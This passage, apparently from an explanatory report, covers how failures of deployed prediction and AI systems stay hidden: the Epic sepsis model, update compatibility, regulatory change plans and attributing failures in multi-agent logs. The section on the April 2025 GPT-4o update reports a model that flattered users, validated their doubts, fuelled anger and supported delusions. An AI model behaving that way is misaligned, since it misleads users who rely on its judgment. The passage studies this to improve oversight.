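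AI can save radiologists far more work in screening because almost everyone screened is healthy. Ridley's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload* describes an early simulation with mammograms from more than 7,000 Swedish women, in which radiologists could have skipped more than 60% of the images without missing a cancer. Eisemann and colleagues ran a similar calculation on the much larger German data. They assumed that nobody read the mammograms Vara's software had tagged as normal, although radiologists had read them all. Under that assumption, radiologists would have had 57% fewer mammograms to read. The AI group's detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than the comparison group's, and its recall rate 15% lower.

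In the data behind this calculation, radiologists found 45 cancers among 262,055 mammograms tagged as normal, or one in about 5,800. They also recalled 3,022 women who turned out not to have cancer. If each of the two readings took 39 seconds, the average for normal-tagged mammograms in the AI viewer, radiologists spent about 126 hours for every cancer they found. They spent about 18 minutes per cancer on the safety-net alerts, assuming the median reading time of 99 seconds.

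In the deferral formula, those 126 hours are the cost c(x), and a service has to weigh them and the false alarms against 45 missed cancers. Where radiologists are short of time, they might save more lives by spending those hours on other work. But the 45 include only cancers that radiologists noticed. Nobody can count the cancers that both the radiologists and the software missed until they appear as interval cancers or at a later screening. Eisemann and colleagues want guidelines, a risk assessment and a review of the legal implications before AI-supported reading replaces double reading.

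A service that did leave images unread would also need a way to notice if the software got worse. Checking a random sample, as Utah plans to do with prescriptions, would reveal little. If radiologists read 5% of the 262,055 mammograms, they would expect to find about two cancers, too few to distinguish a decline in the software from chance variation. The service could learn more by linking every unread mammogram to the cancer registry, though the results might take two years.

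## A sepsis alert whose failures went unnoticed

In 2018, Epic Systems released a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Hundreds of US hospitals were using it by the time a large outside test in 2021 found that it missed two thirds of cases. One might expect hospitals to have noticed the problem sooner, because sepsis usually becomes apparent much faster than a cancer that screening misses, which can take two years to appear.

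Epic sells electronic patient record systems, which 56% of US hospitals and health systems used in 2021, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic's sepsis model used each patient's record to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100 about every 15 minutes. Each hospital chose the score that triggered an alert. As with the fraud department's scored alert, clinicians decided what to do and did it themselves. Unlike the fraud investigator, they also saw the patients who had no alert.

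The model was a weighted sum of facts in the patient's record, much simpler than an AI agent. The failure described here came from a fault that was there from the start, not from an update.

### The 2021 study

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model's scores for 27,697 patients over 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of those stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67%. It generated alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18%, but patients had sepsis in only about 12% of the stays with alerts.

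The usual measure of accuracy for such a model is the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

Much of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic's developers defined it using billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, thought this definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients, though he did not call Epic's analysis wrong. A model trained to find sepsis when clinicians recognised it has little chance to learn about the cases they overlook.

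Even the correct alerts were mostly for patients whom staff were already treating. The model flagged 843 patients with sepsis, of whom only 183 had not received antibiotics in time. Counting false alarms, about one alert in 38 could have made much difference.

### Why nobody on the ward noticed

When the software misses a case of sepsis, staff see no alert, just as they would for a patient who is well. The Michigan patients had no alert in 31,484 stays, and in about 17 of every 18 of those stays they did not develop sepsis. Most would have avoided it whatever the software did, but a nurse could easily take these results as a sign that the tool was reliable. The risk of sepsis was 6.6% for all patients and 5.4% for those without an alert, a difference that nobody can see without counting thousands of cases.

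When the eighteenth patient fell ill, staff could recognise the fever and falling blood pressure themselves. The record would then contain a case of sepsis and its treatment, but nothing to prompt anyone to ask why no alert had come. Staff who were better at spotting sepsis therefore had less reason to investigate the software.

A false alert, on the other hand, looks like caution. A nurse checks the patient and finds nothing definite, and a doctor may order antibiotics to be safe. If the patient stays well, the chart looks the same whether the alert was wrong or the treatment worked. Checking eight patients to find one with sepsis may also seem reasonable when the disease contributes to about a third of hospital deaths.

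### A score that followed the doctors

An alert is most useful before anyone suspects sepsis. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the same model at that stage on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. They counted an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians already suspected sepsis. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, such an order came before the patient met the formal definition.

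| Predictions counted | Area under the curve | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before clinicians showed suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of all these stays, so a patient whom the model flagged before anyone suspected sepsis was about as likely to have it as a patient picked at random.

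Jenna Wiens, who worked on the study, suspects that some of the model's data reflect clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). If a doctor orders a blood culture because she fears sepsis, and the order raises her patient's score, the increase is not independent evidence that she is right.

Any model would do somewhat worse so early in a stay, because the record contains less. The method may also have slightly understated the model's performance. It used each patient's highest score, and patients who never had sepsis or any of those orders had their whole stay to reach a high one. That could help explain a figure below 0.5, but it doesn't make the early alerts useful.

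### The version that replaced it

Epic disputed the 2021 study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic later said the study did not reflect an updated model, according to *Accuracy of Epic’s sepsis model faces scrutiny* in Becker's Hospital Review. The study measured accuracy rather than harm, so it identified no injured patient for whom Epic or a hospital had to answer.

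The second version, released in 2022, combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can tune it on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the health systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. It was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, so the new version does much more than repeat what clinicians already suspect.

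It still produces many false alerts. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 in one health system and 37 in another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. The results also leave out the 10% to 30% of patients with sepsis who met the definition within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available. The model cannot score these patients reliably.

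The number of false alerts depends heavily on how researchers count. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the second version at three hospitals near Boston without showing clinicians the scores. Using only each patient's highest score, they found an area under the curve of 0.86 and six false alerts for each true one. When they instead counted repeated predictions through the stay, as a nurse would see them, the area fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for each true one. These hospitals had not tuned the model. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found 0.84 for a tuned version with a broadly similar way of counting, so 0.62 probably understates performance at hospitals that tune the model.

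By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organisations still used the first, four years after the Michigan study.

### How failures stay hidden elsewhere

A lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Suppose a lender's software refuses 1,000 of 5,000 applicants, and 4% of the 4,000 borrowers default. A fault then makes it refuse another 500 people, chosen at random from those it would have approved. The default rate stays at about 4%, although the lender has turned away about 480 people who would have repaid. The small-business lender had to wait years for enough bad loans to reveal a change, but this lender's repayment records would not reveal the fault however long it waited.

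The sepsis studies have a similar gap. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a case only if the patient eventually had a culture and antibiotics. If the software and the clinicians both missed a patient's sepsis and nobody treated it, the studies counted the patient as not having sepsis and the missing alert as correct.

Some predictions help cause the outcome they predict. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that gives a patient with severe lung failure and a past stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. The hospital reserves its artificial lung machines for patients with at least a 10% chance, so this patient doesn't get one and dies. After more such deaths, developers retrain the model on the new records, and it now gives similar patients a 0% chance. Its predictions look very accurate, but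 some of these patients might have lived with the machine.

Good accuracy after a hospital starts using a model is therefore weak evidence that the model helps. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) considers a simple setting in which doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. It proves that in this setting, a model whose predicted risks match the results both before and after its introduction has not improved anyone's treatment. For example, if a model correctly predicts that 30% of a group will die under the old treatment, and 30% still die after doctors change the treatment because of that prediction, the change made no difference.

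A correct alert can also look false afterwards, if a doctor responds to it and prevents the illness. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest reading the 2021 sepsis result with this possibility in mind. It could explain some of the false alerts, but it is a poor explanation for the 1,709 missed cases, because there was no alert for a doctor to respond to. If prevented cases are included and counted as caught, the model's alerts would have had to prevent 866 cases for it to have caught half of the total, which is more than the 843 it visibly caught.

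Averages can hide a group of patients for whom an alert works badly. Dutta and colleagues found an overall area under the curve of 0.89 across 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals. About two thirds of the patients went home from the emergency department, and hardly any of them had sepsis. The alert can fairly easily score a patient with a sprained ankle lower than one with sepsis, and many such comparisons raise the average. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, who made up about three quarters of the sepsis cases, the area under the curve was only 0.75. Tuttle and colleagues found 0.86 overall but 0.75 for patients over 69, who made up more than half of the sepsis cases.

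Software that writes fluently can hide a mistake in a single case. For example, a language model summarising a patient's notes might write "no known drug allergies" because it failed to read a scanned letter about a penicillin allergy. It would correctly write the same sentence for a patient without allergies. An older program might have left the field blank, which a doctor would probably have asked about.

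### Ways to find them

Hospitals can run a model silently before they use it, as Dutta and colleagues did for more than five months. The software scores real patients, but clinicians don't see the scores, so the predictions can't change the outcomes. The test has to be local, because the first Epic model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several conditions and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Combining the results of outside tests is still useful for judging a product as a whole. In a review of 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, described by TechTarget, the sepsis model averaged 0.65, close to what Michigan had found in 2021.

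Once clinicians see the alerts, a hospital needs a comparison group to learn whether the alerts help. It could withhold the scores for randomly chosen patients or from randomly chosen teams. If 10% of patients with sepsis die and the alerts would reduce this to 8%, a trial needs about 3,200 patients with sepsis in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the rate in the 2021 study, Michigan would need more than two years to enroll that many patients, and a trial that assigned whole teams would take longer, so Epic might have changed the model before the trial ended.

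Withholding scores also raises an ethical objection, because it may put patients at risk once the tool has become part of standard care, as Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) point out in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. That is a good reason to run the trial at the start, when nobody yet knows whether the tool helps. The paper proposes a statistical alternative that estimates how many illnesses the extra treatment prevented and corrects the accuracy figures accordingly. This method worked well in simulations, but it needs a sound estimate of the treatment's effect and covers only tools that make one prediction per patient, which excludes a sepsis score that changes every 15 minutes.

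Having a doctor review randomly chosen records is cheaper and would have worked well here. In the records of 200 random Michigan patients who had no alert, she could have expected to find about 11 with sepsis. If the model had caught 80% of cases with the same number of alerts, she could have expected to find about three. At 15 minutes a record, the review would take 50 hours. She would have to read the notes and test results, because a search for antibiotic orders would again miss patients whom nobody treated. The same method is almost useless for mammograms that software tags as normal, because missed cancers are so rare.

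### What reports of harm leave out

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) searched this database for reports on 823 devices that use AI or machine learning, and found 943 from 2010 to 2023. Two products, one that identifies microbes and one that measures blood glucose, accounted for 594 of them. Their makers may have reported more diligently, and the database does not record how often people use each device, so the counts don't show that these two were the most dangerous.

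The reports often lack the facts an investigator would need. None gave the location of the event, and 73% did not record whether the person reporting it was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. The date was missing from 32%. Only two reports recorded a death, and in both the text indicated that the device was not the cause.

The main problem is that the system collects individual events, while many AI failures appear only across a group, and better forms would not solve this. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that tells each of 100 patients that they have an 80% chance of a disease, when only 30 have it. No single case can reveal this large error, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease may still be healthy. Doctors may also ignore a tool they find unhelpful, and nobody files a report about that.

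The report categories are another obstacle. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) sorted reports up to August 2024 into 27 broad types of device problem. The software category includes both AI systems and ordinary programs, so a count of its reports doesn't separate a model's wrong predictions from frozen screens.

Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers report every three months on a model's performance and on changes to its training data and conditions of use. For a sepsis alert, the most useful number would be the share of sepsis cases that had no alert beforehand. Michigan's hospitals had about 730 sepsis cases every three months, enough to estimate that the first Epic model missed between roughly 64% and 70% of them.

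## Model updates and the people who rely on the old behaviour

A nurse who has worked with the same sepsis alert for two years may have learned that it often misses elderly patients, so she watches them closely herself and relies on the alert for everyone else. That routine may not suit the next version of the software, which could be better with elderly patients but worse with the patients she no longer watches closely.

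In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this problem with an online game. Participants decided whether objects on a production line were defective. For each object, they could accept an AI adviser's recommendation or work out the answer themselves. Accepting a correct recommendation earned the most, but accepting a wrong one lost more than a correct one earned. The adviser's mistakes followed a pattern, so attentive participants could learn which objects to check.

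Partway through, the researchers replaced the adviser with a more accurate one. Participants did better if the new adviser made mistakes only where the old one had, but worse if it also made mistakes on objects where they had learned to trust the old one, even though the new one was right more often.

Participants in the game soon learned whether each decision had been right, but most real work gives slower feedback. A small-business lender may not find out for years that a loan was bad, so its staff could keep an outdated habit for much longer.

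### Measuring compatibility

To measure how well an update fits what people have learned, Bansal and colleagues ask how many of the old model's correct answers survive it:

C = cases both models get right / cases the old model gets right

A compatibility of 1 means the updated model makes no new mistakes, and 0 means it fails on everything the old model got right.

Suppose the old model gets 80 of 100 cases right, and a person has learned to check and correct the 20 it gets wrong. The new model gets 88 right, but eight of its 12 mistakes are on cases she has learned not to check.

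| Cases | Old model | New model | Does she check? | Final answer before | Final answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | Right | Right | No | Right | Right |
| 8 | Right | Wrong | No | Right | Wrong |
| 16 | Wrong | Right | Yes | Right | Right |
| 4 | Wrong | Wrong | Yes | Right | Right |

Compatibility is 72/80, or 0.90. The model's accuracy has risen from 80% to 88%, but the accuracy of the model and the person together has fallen from 100% to 92%. She still makes 20 checks, but 16 are now unnecessary.

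If she checks exactly the cases that the old model got wrong, joint accuracy after the update is 1 − a(1 − C), where a is the old model's accuracy. Here that is 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.92. The new model's accuracy doesn't appear in the formula because all its improvements are on cases she was already correcting, so they don't raise joint accuracy until she changes which cases she checks.

Once she knows where the new model goes wrong, 12 checks are enough to bring joint accuracy back to 100%. The update therefore benefits a bank that retrains its staff, but installing it overnight without telling anyone would leave the bank worse off.

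Counting correct answers before and after an update can hide new errors. Suppose a bank replays 50 known frauds, and the old and new versions each hold 45 of them. The new version may have caught the five that the old one missed but released five that the old one held. In that case it holds only 40 of the 45 frauds that the old version held, a compatibility of 0.89. The bank has to compare the versions case by case to find these errors.

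Versions of an AI agent are harder to compare because the agent's answers vary from run to run. If an agent has a 90% chance of being right on every case, independently each time, two runs of the same version have a compatibility of about 0.90. A bank should therefore compare the old version with itself first, and treat only a clearly lower score as a sign of change. Staff also could not safely stop checking any group of cases, because such an agent would be equally likely to be wrong on all of them.

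Bansal and colleagues tested ordinary retraining on predictions of reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit risk, and found that it did not produce compatible updates. That is unsurprising, since ordinary training reduces the total error without regard to whether a mistake is old or new. Their remedy is to add a penalty for new mistakes:

new loss = L + λD

L is the usual loss. D, which the researchers call dissonance, is the loss on cases that the old model got right, and λ sets how much it counts. For example, if the new model gives the correct answer a probability of 60%, the usual log loss is 0.51. With λ at 1, the loss doubles to 1.02 if the old model got that case right and stays at 0.51 if it did not. This pushes training to preserve the answers that people rely on. A high enough λ reduces accuracy somewhat, but the researchers found that updates could be more compatible and still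 more accurate than the old model.

*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), a follow-up, adapts this trade-off to individual users. Its example is a doctor who mainly examines moles on faces. She would quickly lose trust in the software if it made new mistakes about faces, but she might never encounter new mistakes about moles on feet.

Usually only the provider can use this remedy, because it requires retraining the model. A provider with thousands of customers cannot fit one update to all their habits, but each customer can measure compatibility on its own cases before switching.

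### What two suppliers' tests missed

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that made it much more eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

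OpenAI watched early use and feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the withdrawal followed widespread complaints, including some that ChatGPT had supported delusions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting the flattery.

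None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on a release measured flattery, and the automated ones generally looked good. The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but people tend to like being agreed with, so a trial that measures what users like is a poor way to detect flattery. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' reaction and released it.

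OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. A credit approver might have been used to describing a loan to ChatGPT and asking whether it seemed sound. If the old version often objected to weak loans, its agreement was some evidence that a loan was sound. After the update, its agreement would have been much weaker evidence, but nothing on her screen would have shown the change.

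Anthropic had a different problem in August and early September 2025, because its models had not changed at all. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces a decline in Claude's answers to three faults in the systems that run the models:

- **Routing:** From 5 August, an error sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic made this worse, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour two days later.
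- **Corrupted output:** From 25 August, a faulty setting occasionally gave a high probability to characters that hardly ever belonged in the answer. A Thai word might appear in the middle of an English sentence, or an obvious mistake in computer code.
- **Word selection:** A shortcut for finding the most probable next words sometimes returned completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this fault, and engineers removed it in late August because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem.

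The last of these resembles Knight Capital's loss, in that a reasonable repair brought an old fault back to life.

Users noticed first and began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not yet tell their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation late in the month, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. Anthropic's public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), lists it as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the routing error began.

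Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The test scores were also noisy, and the faults had different symptoms on different hardware. Privacy rules made the faults harder to reproduce by limiting which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

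A hospital or bank using Claude would have had little chance of finding the routing error early on. If it sent 100 test questions a day and 0.8% of requests went to the wrong server at random, about 45% of days would pass without a test question being misrouted. Even when one was, the answer might have been acceptable. The errors were spread unevenly among real users, because a follow-up question usually went to the same server as the one before it. One analyst could have received several poor answers in an afternoon while her colleagues saw nothing unusual.

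The share of misdirected requests also depended on which cloud service customers used to reach the model. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 traffic on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Two banks using the same version of the same model could therefore have received answers of different quality.

### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

If makers of medical devices needed a new review for every improvement, they would make fewer improvements, but a review means little if the maker can then change the device freely. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) addresses both problems by letting a maker submit a plan for future changes with its application to sell an AI-enabled device. If the FDA authorises the device with the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission for each one.

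A plan has three parts. Imagine that the maker of breast-screening software wants to retrain it later for a new type of X-ray machine.

The description of modifications sets out what will change in the device and its performance. "Retrain the software to read images from this machine as accurately as it reads the others" is specific enough to test, unlike "improve the software as data become available". The changes must also keep the device within its intended use, so the maker could not use the plan to add a prediction of heart disease.

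In the modification protocol, the maker describes how it will collect data, retrain the software, test it, release it and tell users about the change. The maker sets the pass mark before it has any results. For example, it might promise to test the retrained software on 2,000 mammograms not used in training, 400 of them with cancer, and to release the software only if it finds at least as many cancers as the previous version on each type of machine.

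In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks. For example, retraining for the new machine could make the software worse at reading images from an old one. The maker also has to consider the changes in combination, because changes that look beneficial separately, as the parts of OpenAI's update did, may cause problems together.

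A protocol with a pass mark only for overall accuracy would approve the update in the worked example, which raised the model's accuracy from 80% to 88%. Suppose the old screening software marked 320 of the 400 cancers. The maker could require the new version to mark more cancers in total than the old one, including at least 310 of those same 320, a compatibility of 0.97. Better still, it could ask radiologists who know the old version to read some of the images with the new one, which would directly measure the update's effect on radiologists and software working together.

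It is not entirely clear what changes a plan can include. *Indeterminate Change* (FDA Law Blog, 2024), on a draft of similar guidance for all medical devices, questioned why the draft excluded one change involving hospital heart-rhythm alarms, since the change did not seem likely to create a new risk. Baumhardt's *Small Change* (2025) explains that the AI guidance once referred only to machine learning in its title and now covers AI-enabled software generally. She found few other major differences between the draft and the final text.

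A plan suits a maker that controls its own model. It works poorly when the device depends on a general language model that an outside supplier changes, because the maker cannot describe or test a change beforehand if the supplier makes it without notice. The maker could buy access to a fixed version and plan the move to the next one, with tests that the new version must pass. Even that plan might be too broad, because the draft for all devices recommended only a limited number of changes in each plan, and a new language model can differ from its predecessor in many ways.

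The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 similarly requires a new assessment when a high-risk system, such as most software that scores people's creditworthiness, undergoes a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. If a system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial.

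The FDA reviews the plan, whereas providers of credit-scoring systems in the EU generally do their own assessment, so they can write and approve their own lists of expected changes. If an outside supplier alters the general model inside the product, the provider has to judge whether that unplanned change affects compliance. An update that led bank staff to check the wrong cases might well affect it, because the Act requires effective human oversight. But the provider may not know which cases the staff check.

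### Keeping or restoring the old version

A deployer can avoid some surprises through version pinning, which means asking the supplier to keep running one named version until the deployer chooses to move. This gives staff time to test the next version and learn its weaknesses. Pinning would have protected a bank from an update like OpenAI's, if the supplier offered a fixed version. It would not have helped with Anthropic's routing error, because a bank that requested Sonnet 4 would still have got Sonnet 4.

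Staying with an old version has its own risks. Hospitals that kept Epic's first sepsis model, for example, went without a considerably better one. Drift also continues, and a supplier may eventually withdraw the version a deployer depends on.

To guard against unexpected changes, some large, internationally active banks have updated their contracts with AI suppliers to cover notice of changes, according to the Financial Stability Board's June 2026 draft. They also check suppliers' release notes for new AI features they have not approved. This only works if the notes are informative enough, and OpenAI admits that its notes for the April 2025 update were not. The Board suggests that buyers also ask how much human oversight a supplier applies to new releases.

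The same draft warns that a new version can perform worse and that rolling back to the old one can be difficult or even impossible for some forms of AI. The supplier may no longer offer the old version. A system that learns continuously may have no saved copy of its earlier state, and an agent may already have sent payments that the bank cannot recover.

Even a technically perfect rollback can do harm if people have adapted to the new version. In the worked example, suppose staff have learned where the new model goes wrong and now check only those 12 cases. If the bank then restores the old model, their checks will catch only four of its 20 mistakes. Joint accuracy will fall to 84%, below the 92% just after the update. Rollback is therefore safest in the first few days. OpenAI completed its rollback within about a week of the release, probably before many people had got used to the new behaviour.

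If neither version is acceptable, the bank may have to do the work by hand, which the Financial Stability Board lists as a possible exit strategy. The bank then needs staff who can still do that work. DIGIT reports that the final text of October 2026 lists staff losing skills as a risk of AI.

### When to reconsider who does what

Utah's limit on the plausible error rate holds only for the version that handled the cases, and the same applies to any decision about which cases a person should check. A bank or hospital can justify a division of work for one version of a system, in one setting, with staff who know how that version behaves. Several kinds of change should make it look again:

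| What has changed | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Model or settings | The supplier releases a new version | Replay old cases and compare the answers one by one |
| Systems that run the model | The supplier moves traffic to other servers | Send the same test cases regularly through the live service |
| Incoming cases | Thieves switch to smaller payments | Measure error rates on recent cases |
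| Staff or workload | Experienced reviewers leave | Plant known errors and count how many people catch |
| Notice from the supplier | The supplier plans to withdraw the current version | Test the replacement while the old version is still available |

Not every new version calls for a complete redesign. The important figure is how often the new model is wrong on cases that people do not check. In the worked example these are exactly the cases that the old model got right, so the error rate on them is 1 − C. If M is the cost of a mistake and c is the cost of a check that would catch it, people should check all of these cases for now when

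(1 − C) × M > c

If a mistake costs £50 and a check costs £3, full checking saves money when compatibility is below 0.94. It would therefore be worthwhile at the example's 0.90, at least until staff learn where the new model goes wrong. At 0.97 it would cost more than it saved, although the bank might still warn its staff about the new mistakes.

The threshold is far stricter when a mistake costs £8,000, because a £3 check is then worth paying for if compatibility is below about 0.9996. By the same arithmetic as for Utah's renewals, the bank would need to replay about 8,000 cases that the old model got right, without one new mistake, to be 95% confident that compatibility exceeds that threshold. A bank with 1,000 stored cases cannot show that its old division of work is still safe for such payments, even if the new version gets every case right.

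Replaying old cases also depends on knowing that the model has changed, and the users of ChatGPT and Claude didn't know. A simple precaution is to have someone check a small random sample of the cases that people normally skip. If the model has started to get 10% of them wrong, 29 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. If it gets 1% wrong, the same chance takes about 300 checks. A team that checked 30 cases a day would probably notice the 10% error rate on the first day and the 1% rate within about ten days.

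## Finding the cause of a failure and the party that answers for it

Imagine a hospital that uses two AI agents to draft orders for blood thinners. The first looks up the patient's latest kidney test, because failing kidneys clear the drug more slowly, and the second works out a dose. One evening the hospital admits a 60 kg woman with a clot in her leg, and a blood test shows that her kidneys are failing. The hospital has connected the first agent to a copy of the records that refreshes once a week, so the agent misses this result and retrieves a normal one from four months earlier. The second agent then drafts an order for 60 mg of enoxaparin twice a day, when a patient with such poor kidney function should get that dose once a day.

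A nurse with authority to approve these orders sees the dose and the words "Kidney function: normal", with no date. It is her 70th order of the shift, and she approves it. Three days later the patient has a serious bleed. The hospital then learns that the supplier had updated the model behind both agents a week before the order.

Both the supplier and the woman need to know what caused the failure, the supplier to decide whether to withdraw its update and the woman to find out who will pay for her care. But knowing the cause won't be enough for her to work out whom she can sue.

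### The decisive error

In 2025 Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published Who&When, a benchmark for failure attribution, which means finding the component, step or party that caused a failure. It contains 184 logs of tasks that teams of AI agents failed, mostly questions that required web searches and calculation. An algorithm assembled the teams behind 126 of the logs. The other 58, which are longer, came from a team that people designed. Experts marked the responsible agent and the "decisive error" in each log.

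The decisive error is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success:

t* = min{t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τₜ) = 0}

Here τ is the failed run, τₜ is the same run with step t corrected and everything after it free to change, and Z is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. In the hospital, the first agent's search would have led to a safe dose if it had found the new kidney test. A better draft or a refusal by the nurse would also have protected the patient, but those steps came later, so the search is the decisive error. The update happened before the log begins, so it cannot be the decisive error, however much it contributed.

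Zhang and colleagues had language models read the logs and identify the agent and the step that caused the failure. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. *StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a random guess at the step is right about 15% of the time in the shorter logs and 5% in the longer ones, so the models barely improved on chance at finding the step.

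### Better results, mostly on planted errors

Methods improved a lot in 2026. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) correctly identified the agent responsible for the failure in 72.3% of the Who&When logs and the step that caused it in 52.7%. The software first maps which earlier steps each step took information from. It then marks steps that may have broken the task's requirements and traces the information that went into and out of each one. Finally, a language model judges which correction would have made the task succeed.

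In one log, an agent retrieved a correct table of film rankings at step 12. A second agent overlooked the film *Demon Slayer* in the table at step 16, so the team gave the wrong total at step 19. The software correctly identified step 16 as the error. In the hospital's failure, by contrast, the second agent reasoned from a result that was already out of date.

Some reported scores depend heavily on the model that reads the logs. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) reports step accuracy of 52.0% on the shorter Who&When logs and 29.3% on the longer ones. *ReCast* (2026) reports 39.8% and 24.1% from its own run of the same method on DeepSeek V4 Flash. The *ReCast* method trains a small network on a language model's internal signals as the model reads a log, and reached 45.4% and 33.3%.

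Methods for finding the step that caused a failure score highest on errors that researchers planted. *Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) contains 12,326 such failures, each made by replaying a successful run exactly up to some point and then inserting a mistake. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 natural failures with much fuller records. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple method that compares the words in each step. The method was right on 90.9% of the text logs in *Who&When Pro* and 27.1% of the failures from TraceElephant.

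| Failures | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, natural | Best results of Zhang and colleagues | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, natural | Deng and colleagues | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| TraceElephant, natural | Chen and colleagues | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| TraceElephant, natural | Duan and colleagues | Not reported | 27.1% |
| Who&When Pro, planted | Deng and colleagues | 85.4% | 80.3% |
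| Who&When Pro, planted | *ReCast* | Not reported | 91.4% |

The method mostly compares words, so it probably found nine in ten planted errors because those errors tended to have distinctive wording. Nobody planted the hospital's error, and "Kidney function: normal" looks like thousands of correct entries. The hospital can therefore expect the method to identify the right step perhaps a third to half of the time.

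On one group of TraceElephant failures, the first choice in *ReCast* was right only 35.7% of the time, but the true step was among its top five choices 78.0% of the time. The first choice is too unreliable for assigning blame, but the top five are still useful to an investigator because reading five steps is much quicker than reading a whole log.

A user's complaint can also help find the cause of a failure. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the complaint and works backwards to the steps that could have produced the problem. If a pharmacist wrote "why did this order use a test from four months ago?", the search would have an obvious place to start. In 50 logs from telecommunications work, the method found at least one true cause 47% of the time, but on average only about a fifth of the steps it named were true causes. Stronger language models did not clearly do better.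 A hospital that treated every named step as a true cause would wrongly blame many components, and perhaps the people responsible for them.

### Experts disagree about the cause

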